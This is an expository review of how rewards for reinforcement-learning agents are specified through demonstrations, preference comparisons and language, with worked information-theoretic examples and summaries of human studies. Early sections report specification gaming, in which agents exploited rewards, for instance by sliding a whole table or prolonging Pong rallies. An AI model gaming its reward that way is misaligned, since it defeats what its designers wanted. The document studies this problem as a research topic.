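# Language instructions as reward specification in reinforcement learning, compared with demonstrations and rankings

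## Demonstrations, rankings and language as ways to specify a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. Programmers usually write the rule for assigning the reward by hand, but people can also specify it without programming by demonstrating the task, ranking the program's attempts, or saying in ordinary words what they want. Researchers who favour language argue that it takes less effort than demonstrations, needs fewer inputs than rankings, suits tasks built from objects and their relations, and can be used by people with no technical training. How far these claims hold depends on how each kind of input is turned into a reward.

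### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

Suppose a one-armed robot has to clear a dinner table. At each time step, the robot (the agent) is in a state s, which consists of the positions of the cups, the plates and its own arm. It takes an action a, a small movement of the arm or gripper, which leads to a new state. The sequence of states and actions in one attempt is a trajectory, and the rule that picks an action in each state is the policy. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of these numbers, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot learns to grip a cup by trial and error rather than by explicit programming. Most of its movements are useless at first, and the training algorithm makes those that preceded high totals more frequent.

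Roy's (2024) doctoral thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likens the reward to the score in a game rather than to a road map for solving the task. The designer only has to be able to rate a solution, not produce one, so the agent can become better at the task than the designer.

The obvious reward for clearing the table is 1 when the table is clear and 0 otherwise. It is accurate but nearly useless for learning, since a robot that moves at random may never clear a table and so never receive a 1. Booth, Knox and colleagues note in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that rewards which match a task's true measure of success are often sparse in this way, so experts replace them with denser ones found by ad hoc trial and error. A denser reward might give one point for each cup that leaves the table, but a robot could then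 get full marks by sweeping the cups onto the floor.

Real systems have failed in much the same way. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated robot that had to slide a block along a table and learned to slide the whole table, and a simulated car that was rewarded for keeping up its speed and spun in circles. DeepMind (2020) calls such behaviour specification gaming and attributes it to how the task is specified, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) calls correct specification "a notoriously difficult task". Part of the trouble, on Roy's account, is that designers write the rule with particular situations in mind, while the agent encounters others. Patching the rule is also hard, because its parts compete and their effects add up over time.

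Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that the reward for a robot cleaning a table has to be a function of the robot's sensors. No sensor measures whether the table is clean, which is why a reward model is appealing. A reward model is a reward function that a system learns from data people supply.

### Demonstrations

A person steers a robot arm through a task a few times. Inverse reinforcement learning then looks for a reward function under which those trajectories count as good behaviour. The algorithm starts with an initial reward function, finds a policy that does well under it, and compares that policy's behaviour with the demonstrations. It then changes the reward function to narrow the gap and repeats the process.

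To compare them it needs some assumption about how demonstrations relate to reward. The most influential one comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). In Roy's notation, the probability of a trajectory τ under a reward function r is

P(τ | r) ∝ exp( Σ r(s, a) ),

where the sum runs over every state and action in τ. Two trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely. If one total is higher by 2, that trajectory is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The demonstrator may therefore make mistakes, but costly mistakes should be rare. Fitting the model means choosing r so that the demonstrated trajectories become probable compared with everything else the robot could have done.

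Many reward functions pass this kind of test. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal, including the demonstrations. The exponential formula rules out that reward, because it would make careful clearing no more likely than random flailing, but other ambiguities remain. Adding the same constant to every trajectory's total does not change the probabilities, because the constant cancels when they are scaled to sum to one. More seriously, data cannot distinguish between things that always occur together. If the person always puts the cups in the left-hand cupboard, the demonstrations fit a reward for putting cups in any cupboard, for putting them in that cupboard, and for finishing with the arm on the left.

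Palan and colleagues observed this with a real robot. Fifteen people each gave five demonstrations of reaching for a goal while avoiding an obstacle and keeping the arm low. In several cases the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. When the experimenters tested the robot with the obstacle closer, the arm did not try to reach the goal.

Demonstrations also require someone who is able to give them. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in an extended abstract of the maximum-entropy work, say that showing good behaviour is often easier than tuning an agent's parameters, which is surely true of driving a car. It is much less true of a seven-joint robot arm controlled by keyboard. Many of Palan and colleagues' users struggled with this, and several complained about it. Palan and colleagues also cite evidence that people do not want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they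 do. If so, even a perfect demonstration of their own driving would teach the car the wrong behaviour.

A less demanding method uses only the end of each demonstration. Stanford CS 224R's lecture slides *Learning Rewards* describe training a classifier to tell successful states from unsuccessful ones and using its output as the reward. In one robot experiment with 50 demonstrations, direct imitation succeeded 26 percent of the time, while a policy trained on such a classifier succeeded 62 percent of the time. However, reinforcement learning steers the agent toward states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes. The usual remedy is to keep expanding the classifier's examples of failure with states that the agent visits.

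### Rankings

Many people who could not steer a robot arm could still watch two attempts and say which was better. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) bases a research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Learning from preference comparisons applies this assumption.

Christiano and colleagues made the method work with deep neural networks. Their system runs three processes at once:

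1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts the resulting trajectories into clips of one or two seconds and shows pairs of clips to a person, who picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare.
3. The system refits the reward model to all the answers so far, and the new model goes back to the agent.

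The link between answers and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A. The probability that the person prefers A to B is then

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / ( exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) ).

If two clips have equal total rewards, each has a predicted 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of two raises it to 88 percent, much as a gap in Elo ratings predicts the result of a chess game. This is the same exponential assumption as in the maximum-entropy formula, applied to two trajectories instead of all possible ones. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predicted probabilities best match the recorded choices. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because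 people still make mistakes when one clip is far better.

People have to keep comparing the agent's behavior throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, agents exploited gaps in the reward model. One agent playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

Contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average query, which asked them to choose between two clips. With 700 of these comparisons, agents came close to the results of training on the true reward across a set of simulated robot tasks. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results. The researchers themselves answered 900 queries in under an hour to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. Training takes this many comparisons because each one provides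 at most one bit of information.

Language was already part of these experiments, although not as an input to the agent. Christiano and colleagues gave the contractors a one- or two-sentence description of the task before they compared any clips. For a simulated walking robot, they asked for clips in which it was "standing upright", and the agent learned better from the human comparisons than from artificial ones computed from the true reward. People were translating a sentence into hundreds of small judgements about clips, and specifying the reward in language amounts to having a machine do that translation.

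Demonstrations and rankings can also be combined, as in DemPref, an early system that Palan and colleagues built. They describe comparisons as more accurate but less informative than demonstrations, so DemPref uses a demonstration to find the rough region that contains the right reward, then comparisons to narrow it down. In three simulated tasks, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons did as well as 20, 30 and 35 comparisons alone, respectively. On the simulated robot arm, however, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one.

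The fifteen people in the robot study also trained the arm with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons instead of five demonstrations. They judged the resulting robot better at the task and preferred the system, but did not rate it as significantly easier to use. The computer took about 45 seconds to generate each query. One participant found it hard to tell what the comparisons were about and wanted the system to explain them in words, for instance by saying which trajectory was supposed to avoid collisions better.

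### Language

To use an instruction such as "Put the cups in the cupboard" as a reward, a system must turn it into a number and connect words like "cup" to pixels. Making that connection is called grounding. In a typical system, one part of a neural network encodes the sentence, another encodes what the agent observes or does, and a final part scores how well the two match. The network learns from matched and mismatched pairs, and its score becomes the reward. This language-conditioned reward resembles the classifier of successful states, but it also takes a sentence as input, so one model can serve many tasks.

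The sentence may be an instruction, such as the one about the cupboard, or a description, such as "dirty plates on the table are bad, broken ones are worse". Either way it will leave things out. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) give the example of an instruction to jump over a snake, which doesn't mention that the agent may first have to walk up to it. People also use different words for the same thing ("jump", "hop") and give instructions at different levels of detail, from a goal down to single movements.

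A language-conditioned reward can serve as the agent's only reward, as in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018). There, a reward model learns from examples of completed instructions, and the policy learns by maximising that model's output. One instruction is to build an L-like shape from red blocks, and a rule for this is awkward to write by hand because many arrangements satisfy it. The instruction and the model's grounding of it together determine what counts as success, so the agent learns the wrong task if the grounding is wrong.

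More often, according to Roy, researchers add the language reward to one that already exists:

R′ = R + λR_NLP.

R is the existing reward, R_NLP is a score for the agent's progress on what the words describe, and λ is a weight. If R is zero everywhere, language is the only reward. Otherwise, the words may serve a purpose quite different from specifying the task.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward R was 1 for reaching a goal position and 0 otherwise, Goyal and colleagues added a bonus for actions that matched a sentence such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". At each step, their network estimates the probability that the sentence and the actions so far are related, and φ is that probability minus the probability that they are unrelated. The bonus is γφ at the current step minus φ at the previous step, where γ is the discount factor. In the discounted sum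 over a whole trajectory, all terms but the first and last cancel, so an agent cannot accumulate reward by repeating whatever the sentence mentions. Goyal and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under R remains optimal with the bonus.

In that design the words help the agent find the goal sooner, but the hand-written reward R alone still defines the goal. Such an experiment can show that language speeds up learning, but not that it can replace a hand-written reward. Other ways of computing R_NLP don't guarantee that R alone defines the goal, and λ then determines how far the words can override R. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) draws much the same distinction, between tasks that language defines and tasks in which it merely assists, and places added rewards nearer to assistance.

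### The argument for language

Roy sets out the case for language in a few sentences of the thesis's literature review (section 3.2.3). It contains four claims:

- Language is less demanding of people than complete demonstrations.
- Language is more sample-efficient than preference rankings.
- Language naturally captures relations between objects and the way an environment is composed of parts.
- People can use language to set an agent's objectives, or to change its behaviour, without a technical background.

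He is cautious in his claims about demonstrations and rankings, saying only that language "could represent" such a source of supervision, but he states his claims about composition and technical background without that qualification. He cites no study that directly compares language with either demonstrations or rankings. The thesis doesn't make that comparison either, since its four articles are about imitation learning, coordination between agents, constraints on behaviour and the design of molecules.

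Roy compares language with demonstrations only on how demanding each is, and with rankings only on how much input each needs. He does not claim that writing a sentence takes less effort than making a comparison, and it probably does not. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds for each choice, and few people could think of a useful instruction and type it in that time.

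People without a technical background can give rankings as well as language instructions. Christiano and colleagues made teaching by non-experts one of their aims, and most of their contractors' work came from people who knew nothing about the environments or the algorithm. Being usable by lay people therefore distinguishes language from hand-written code, and perhaps from operating a robot arm, but not from rankings.

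Of the advantages claimed for language, composition is the hardest for rankings and demonstrations to match. "Put the blue cup behind the plate" covers every position of the cup and the plate. A set of comparisons would have to vary both positions to rule out a preference for, say, the back of the table. Luketina and colleagues open their survey with the need to exploit the world's compositional and relational structure, and cite instructions such as reaching the cell above the westernmost rock. But a sentence can express a relation that the reward model does not represent. Goyal and colleagues' network, for example, receives only the frequency of each action and no information about objects. They suggest that this was enough because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction. Luketina and colleagues also report that most work up to 2019 used artificial language, produced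 from templates with a small vocabulary.

Parts of the argument predate the thesis. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that language is a natural form of feedback for humans and would let users give it "much more efficiently", provided a system can translate what they say into the rigid format that a reward model trains on. They also argue against relying on demonstrations, since it is much easier to tell a robot that you would like coffee every morning at eight than to make yourself coffee at eight for several days while it watches. The example is persuasive about effort, but it assumes that the robot already knows what coffee, morning and eight o'clock are.

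Roy cites Luketina and colleagues for the usefulness of language where data are scarce. However, they mostly use "sample efficiency" to mean the number of interactions an agent needs with its environment, which can run to millions or billions in ordinary reinforcement learning. Goyal and colleagues likewise measure their gains in steps of play. Fewer steps reduce computer time or wear on a robot, but they don't reduce the number of sentences the user has to write, and a comparison with rankings depends on what the user has to provide. Christiano and colleagues note that an agent's interactions are often far easier to obtain than a person's.

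### Three costs

"Less demanding" and "more sample-efficient" can each refer to several things. An input that is less demanding in one respect may be more demanding in another, so three kinds of demand need to be considered separately.

Demonstrations, rankings and language differ in how much time, skill and concentration a single input takes. A comparison takes very little effort, while a demonstration on a robot arm takes a lot. A sentence lies somewhere between, depending on how carefully the user has to word it.

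The methods also differ in how many inputs the user must give before the agent does what the user wants. Palan and colleagues chose the quantities for their robot study so that a simulated agent would learn about equally well from five demonstrations as from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. On that task, four additional demonstrations were therefore worth roughly 15 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues, who started without demonstrations and trained a neural network, needed hundreds or thousands of comparisons. With language, the hope is that one instruction will be enough.

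That hope depends on the remaining requirement, grounding data, which is everything the system learned word meanings from before the current user gave an instruction. Goyal and colleagues gave their agent a single sentence for each new task. To make that sentence usable, they first cut 2,708 three-second clips from recordings of people playing the game and paid online workers to describe them. Three workers described each clip, and 6,870 descriptions remained after the researchers removed remarks like "Good game!" and other poor answers, which implies a loss of about 15 percent. This is modest evidence that people without technical training can supply usable language, although somebody had to check what they wrote.

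Whether language saves human time depends heavily on whether the work of collecting descriptions is counted, as a rough calculation shows. The paper gives no timings, but if each description took 30 seconds, the 6,870 that were kept represent about 57 hours of work. At four seconds each, 700 comparisons take about 47 minutes. If one sentence could really replace 700 comparisons, language would save time only after about seventy tasks in the same environment. This figure is only illustrative, because the two experiments used different environments and Goyal and colleagues' agent also had a hand-written reward. But the general pattern should hold: comparisons take about the same amount of work again for each new task, while grounding data takes a lot of work to collect but can be shared across many tasks and users, so language seems to require almost no work from someone who can use existing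 data.

Luketina and colleagues expected in 2019 that models pretrained on large bodies of text would reduce the need for data from the task itself, so that a relatively small set of instructions or descriptions might be enough. They also expected such models to help agents follow new wordings of familiar requests, so that an agent trained on "fetch a stick" could also follow "return with a stick". They did not expect an agent to know from words alone what an object it had never encountered looks like.

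## Theory: how much each kind of input reveals about the reward

The more an agent can learn from each demonstration, comparison or sentence, the fewer a person has to supply. Comparing how much these inputs reveal requires a theory that describes them in the same terms. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan treat every input as a choice. The person could have given the agent other inputs, and picked this one because it roughly serves the reward they have in mind.

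### One formula for all three

The model has two ingredients: the set C of options open to the person, and a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to trajectories of the robot. The grounding function is necessary because only trajectories earn reward, and a sentence such as "Do not go over the water" has none of its own. Given a reward function r, the probability that the person picks option c is

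P(c | r) = exp( β · R(c) ) / Σ exp( β · R(c′) ),

where R(c) is the expected reward of the trajectories that ψ assigns to c, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very large β they always choose the best. A robot that observes c can then use Bayes' rule to shift its belief toward the rewards that make c a likely choice.

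In a comparison, C contains the two trajectories the person is shown, and ψ maps each one to itself, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. In a demonstration, C contains every trajectory the person could have produced, which gives the maximum-entropy formula. For an utterance, C contains everything the person might have said, and ψ maps each utterance to all the trajectories consistent with it, with equal probability. For example, ψ maps "Avoid the rug" to every path that stays off the rug, so R(c) is the average reward of those paths.

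The options a person chooses from limit what the choice can reveal about the reward. Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a rug, and a person prefers a path around the rug to a path over it. If both paths end at the goal, the robot learns that the rug is bad to walk on, but nothing about the goal. If the person instead demonstrates the same path around the rug, the robot also learns that reaching the goal is good, because the person could have stopped somewhere else.

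The robot knows for certain what the options were only when it learns from a comparison. For demonstrations and language it has to assume a set of options, which Jeon and colleagues call risky because a wrong assumption can make the inferred reward worse. But the sentences a person could have said also help the robot interpret the one they chose. For example, a robot that stands still has obeyed "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. This kind of inference, which linguists call pragmatic, follows from the formula because the other sentences appear in the denominator. Jeon and colleagues point out that their model of language is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of pragmatic reasoning.

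### At most one bit per comparison

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With m such answers, a learner can distinguish at most 2^m possibilities, so it needs at least log₂ N answers to identify one of N equally likely rewards. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, use this argument to prove a lower bound on the number of comparisons any algorithm needs to recover a ranking.

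By the same reasoning, one choice from a finite set of |C| options carries at most log₂ |C| bits. Allowing the answer "equal" raises the maximum for a comparison to 1.58 bits. Ranking four trajectories means choosing among 24 orders, which carries at most 4.6 bits, but it also takes the person longer. The maximum for a sentence is much higher because the person could have used so many other sentences.

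### An illustration with eight types of object

Suppose a robot collects objects from a table. Each object is pink or blue, round or square, and filled or hollow, which makes eight types. Each type is either good (+1) or bad (−1), so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rewards. If all are equally likely, identifying the correct one takes eight bits of information. Assume for now that the person teaching the robot never makes a mistake.

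With yes-or-no comparisons, the robot needs at least eight answers, and eight are enough if each question compares taking one type of object with taking nothing. Asking which of two types is better takes more questions, because the two are equally good half the time. The person then has to guess, so answers to these questions give only half a bit of information on average.

Now suppose the person says, "Filled pink and hollow blue are good." This covers four types, since each phrase includes both the round and the square objects. If the listener knows the words and takes unnamed types to be bad, this one message identifies the reward. This is consistent with the limit on information, because the speaker chose the message from at least 256 possible ones. Half of the information comes from the assumption about unnamed types. Without it, the sentence leaves the other four types open, so 16 rewards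 would remain and the robot would need four more answers.

The example suits language well, but it isn't unusual. If any description by shared features, such as "filled pink" or "square", counts as one phrase, then 158 of the 256 rewards need at most two phrases, 88 need three and 10 need four. A reward with more than four good types therefore never requires listing them one by one. This is the compositional advantage that Roy claims for language. It shrinks when the reward has no pattern. With ten features there would be 1,024 types, and most of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rewards would have no short description.

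People's wishes probably have patterns, but a robot learning from comparisons can use them too. If it knew in advance that a single phrase would be enough to specify the reward, only 28 rewards would be possible, and it would need at least five answers instead of eight.

How much one demonstration reveals depends on the scene. If all eight types are on the table and the person takes exactly the ones they want, they choose one of 256 possible collections, so the robot learns all eight bits without any language. If only three types are on the table, it learns three bits and 32 rewards remain possible. If the person may take just one object of those three, the demonstration provides about 0.8 bits, less than a good comparison, because the robot can't tell whether the objects left behind were bad or just no better than the one taken.

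The theory gives no general reason to rank a sentence above a demonstration, though a sentence has the advantage of being able to refer to objects that aren't present.

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, reach a similar ordering for a harder problem. An agent has to find a hidden solution of L steps, with S candidates for each step. Their measure of difficulty grows as S^L if the agent learns only whether the whole attempt was right, as S × L if someone also points out the first wrong step, and as L if they also correct that step. It stays constant if they show the whole solution. For five steps with ten candidates each, ignoring constant factors, these come to 100,000, 50, 5 and 1. By this measure, explanations in words are exponentially better than a bare success signal, but a full demonstration is better still. The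 success signal is also a weaker baseline than a well-chosen comparison, because almost every attempt fails and a failure rules out very little.

The proofs assume that the agent can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with what it was told. Checking it against a sentence requires grounding, the ability to connect words to what they refer to in the environment. The proofs also assume that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no false hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

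### Without a shared vocabulary

"Filled pink and hollow blue are good" gives no information about the reward to a listener who knows none of the words, because it fits all 256 rewards equally well. A comparison of two trajectories still gives that listener up to one bit, because the trajectories can be understood without knowing any words.

A listener might also know the grammar and that the six words name the six features, but not which word names which. The sentence then narrows the 256 rewards to 30, still on the assumption that unnamed types are bad. Picking one of the 30 takes at least five comparisons, rather than the eight needed without the sentence.

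Learning the vocabulary takes more information than learning this one reward. Six words can be matched to six features in 720 ways, so finding the right match takes about 9.5 bits, or at least ten yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Is this one filled?" For a single task, comparisons require eight answers, while language requires ten answers and a sentence. For two tasks, language requires ten answers and two sentences, compared with sixteen comparisons, and its advantage grows with every further task. Language overtakes comparisons after far fewer tasks here than with Goyal and colleagues' descriptions, because the vocabulary is tiny.

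### Instructions and descriptions

The sentence about pink and blue objects is a description. An instruction would be something like "Take the filled pink square." In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues find that whether a helpful speaker should describe or instruct depends on how long the listener will act alone.

The setting is a mushroom-picking trip. Mushrooms come in three colours and three textures, making nine kinds, and each mushroom's value is the sum of its colour and texture values. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. Each patch contains three different kinds, and a tourist takes one mushroom from each patch. A guide who knows the values sees the first patch and may give one piece of advice. The horizon H is the number of patches in which the tourist will use that advice.

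An instruction names a kind of item to pick. A literal listener picks that kind if it is available and otherwise picks at random, so the instruction specifies part of a policy. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2". The literal listener rules out every reward function that conflicts with the description and chooses according to the average of those that remain, so the description specifies part of the reward function.

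The speaker model rates an utterance u by the reward that a literal listener would earn after hearing it:

U(u) = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future.

U_present is the expected reward in the patch that the speaker and listener can both see, and U_future is the average over all 84 possible patches. The speaker chooses utterance u with probability proportional to exp(β · U(u)). This has the same form as Jeon and colleagues' formula, with the listener's behaviour as the utterance's grounding.

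At H = 1, a nearly optimal simulated speaker limited to instructions earns the tourist 1.75 on average, the maximum possible. Descriptions do almost as well, because a single feature often identifies the best of the three mushrooms. As H grows, instructions fall behind descriptions because the kind of mushroom an instruction names appears in only a third of later patches. Even the best general instruction, to take spotted green mushrooms, yields 0.75 per later patch, compared with zero for picking at random. The description "Green is +2" helps in 64 of the 84 patches and yields about 1.3 per later patch.

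In the workshop paper *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, which preceded the full study, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) report that simulated speakers who could use both instructions and descriptions used only descriptions once H exceeded 2. Speakers keep using instructions at higher values of H when each patch offers more mushrooms, because a single feature is then less likely to identify the best one.

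A pragmatic listener works backward from the utterance to the reward weights w that would have led a speaker to choose it. The listener doesn't usually know the speaker's horizon, and so infers both together:

P(w | u, s) ∝ Σ P(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w),

where s is the visible patch and the sum runs over possible horizons. An instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking mainly of the current patch, so the listener generalizes cautiously from it. A description suggests a longer view. In the workshop simulations, a listener who assumed a longer horizon than the speaker's overgeneralized and did worse than one who took the words literally.

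To test the models, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to play the guide, and kept 99 after comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, who would visit one, two or four patches. The guides chose what to say from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, producing 2,772 utterances: 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions. They preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the others. The researchers then gave every utterance to several simulated listeners. They also let each listener keep learning by trial and error, and measured the reward lost over 25 picks compared with always picking the best mushroom.

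| Listener | Average reward in a later patch | Reward lost over 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true number | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number | 0.94 | 9.55 |

With a single utterance, the best listener therefore earned a little over half of the possible 1.75 in later patches and lost about a fifth less to trial and error. That is a good result for one choice among 25 options, which can carry at most 4.6 bits. Pragmatic inference raised the value of the average instruction by 0.42 but lowered that of the average description by 0.07, so its gain came entirely from instructions. The model predicted that speakers would exaggerate when that would help the tourist, for example by saying that spotted is +2, but people nearly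 always picked the true value, so a listener who counted on this honesty could have inferred more.

These results count against treating instructions as the natural form of language for reinforcement learning. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, observe that most earlier work on interactive learning from language assumed a particular kind of input, such as commands. But agents usually learn a reward so that they can act by themselves in new situations, where descriptions do better. If the user gives an instruction, the agent should treat it as evidence about what they value as well as an order. Roy's claim that people can use language to set objectives or to change behaviour combines two separate tasks, since descriptions seem suited to setting objectives and instructions to changing behaviour.

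The mushroom result applies most directly to instructions that name one action. "Put the cups in the cupboard" instead states a goal, which applies however the cups are arranged but leaves open what to do with the plates. The experiment also assumed that every listener knew what every utterance meant, which removes the grounding problem.

Descriptions also fit into the general theory. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) lists descriptive feedback alongside ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, and represents it as a choice of a state, an action and a number for how good the pair is.

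### From more bits to better rewards

The counts for the eight objects assumed a person who never errs. A person with β = 1 would take a good object rather than nothing only 73 percent of the time. Each answer would then give the robot 0.16 bits instead of one, so it would need about fifty answers instead of eight. A demonstration with all eight types on the table would give 1.3 bits instead of eight.

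An input that carries more information can cause more errors when it is wrong. If the person says "hollow pink" when they mean "filled pink", the robot gets four of the eight types wrong, whereas one wrong answer to a comparison makes it get only one wrong. A robot that hears a single sentence also has no other input to check it against.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that in simulated grid worlds, demonstrations were the most informative input when the simulated person was highly reliable. Comparisons were more informative when the person was erratic, even with the same β for both, because an erratic demonstrator can pick from a huge number of uninformative trajectories that a well-designed comparison leaves out. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because the robot drew confident conclusions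 from mistakes. In a study where seven people gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls, the robot inferred the reward better when it first estimated each person's β from tasks with a known reward. The experiments didn't include language, so they don't show how reliable people are when they phrase a request.

Answers can also be ambiguous, which is a separate problem from random error. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people may split evenly between two options because the options are about equally good or because the difference is hard to notice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both cases imply a small difference in reward. In Xing's model, the information per answer is proportional to the square of the attention a person gives to the difference, so with half the attention, about four times as many answers are needed for the same information.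 If attention varies between pairs, the fitted reward can rank the best of three options second even when the majority chose the better option in every pair.

Xing also examined 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers. About 4.2 percent of the variation in the votes was cyclic, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, compared with 2.5 percent expected by chance. No single reward scale can represent such cycles, but the resulting loss was only 0.0034 bits per comparison. Xing does not claim that limited attention caused the cycles.

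Language may help when differences are hard to see. A person who can't spot a hairline crack in a video clip can still say that cracked plates are bad, but the robot then needs a way to detect the crack.

A wrong model of the person giving the input can be worse than noise. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), Freedman, Shah and Dragan give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheap ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging. When the paper simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds, a wrong assumption about the person's options usually made no difference (the median loss was zero for every class of error). In the worst class, however, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. In that class, the person chose the best of their poor options,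 but the robot believed they had better ones and had chosen the worst. It concluded that the person wanted long walks through lava, the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few.

A robot that takes unnamed types to be bad runs the same risk, because it assumes that the speaker considered all eight. If the speaker never noticed the hollow pink objects, or didn't bother to mention them, the one-message solution is wrong, and the robot can't tell from the message. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that when a robot can't tell whether a person is deliberately teaching, a literal interpretation is the more robust choice, and their experiments with human data support this. But a robot that interprets messages literally gives up some of the information that makes language look so efficient. Sumers and colleagues'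 listener is a compromise, since it estimates how far ahead the speaker was looking instead of assuming it.

Comparisons can also reveal more if the learner chooses its questions well. Jamieson and Nowak consider the task of ranking n objects that lie at known positions in d-dimensional space, where a person prefers objects closer to some ideal point. If the learner picks questions at random, it has to ask about almost every pair, which means nearly 4,950 questions for 100 objects. If it skips every question whose answer follows from earlier ones, the average number of questions grows only in proportion to d log n.

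Jeon and colleagues let the robot choose the type of input as well, and found that demonstrations were best at first and comparisons later. This supports the order that Palan and colleagues used in DemPref, although Ghosal and colleagues show that the best order can reverse when the demonstrator is unreliable.

Good questions bring the information in each answer closer to the limit of one bit, but Xing shows that they don't make up for a person's lack of attention. Jamieson and Nowak need far fewer questions because they know beforehand where the objects lie in the space. Someone has to collect the data to learn those positions, just as someone has to collect data to learn the meanings of words.

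## Laboratory games in which people teach by message or by demonstration

Two people who speak the same language already know what "pink" and "square" refer to, so they can teach each other without first learning a vocabulary. Games in which people teach each other therefore show what language can achieve when grounding is no longer an obstacle. They also measure how much of the information in a message or a demonstration a real learner uses, which counting bits does not capture.

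### Teaching a rule about coloured shapes

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, built an online game much like the example with eight types of object. Each round starts with 20 objects, five in each corner of the screen. Every object is pink or blue, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and collecting it earns or loses one point according to a hidden rule. The learner steers a character to collect objects but can't see their values. The teacher sees the objects and their values but can't collect anything. The learner has 30 seconds to plan and eight seconds to collect objects, after which both players see the net score. Then the teacher either sends chat messages, to which the learner can't reply, or plays the same round while the learner watches. Each pair used the same teaching method for all ten rounds.

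The rules came in three levels of complexity, measured by the length of the shortest logical formula that expresses each rule. The simplest rules use one feature, as in "pink is good", and have a complexity of 1. Rules at the middle level combine two features, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and have a complexity of 4. The most complex rules use all three features and have a complexity of 6.

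After the last round, learners said whether each of the eight types was worth +1 or −1, or that they didn't know. Accuracy was the number of correct answers out of eight. Among the 208 pairs who finished, accuracy fell as the rules became more complex, but learners taught in words got more answers right than those taught by demonstration, and their lead grew with complexity. The regression coefficients were 0.38 for language and 0.11 for its interaction with complexity, both highly significant. They imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rule, 2.3 times for the middle one and 3.6 times for the hardest.

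Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. For instance, if the teacher collected mostly triangles, learners might conclude that all triangles, and only triangles, were good. This effect was weak (p = 0.045). Teachers of both kinds struggled to convey the hardest rule, though some may not have tried to, since a simplified rule can earn a decent score.

The demonstrations probably contained enough information to identify the rule, but people failed to work it out. Four of the eight types are good, and a learner who watched nine replays before the final round would have seen the teacher take several objects in each, so the teacher probably took every good type more than once. The human results don't carry over directly to inverse reinforcement learning, because a computer with a better memory might work out the rule.

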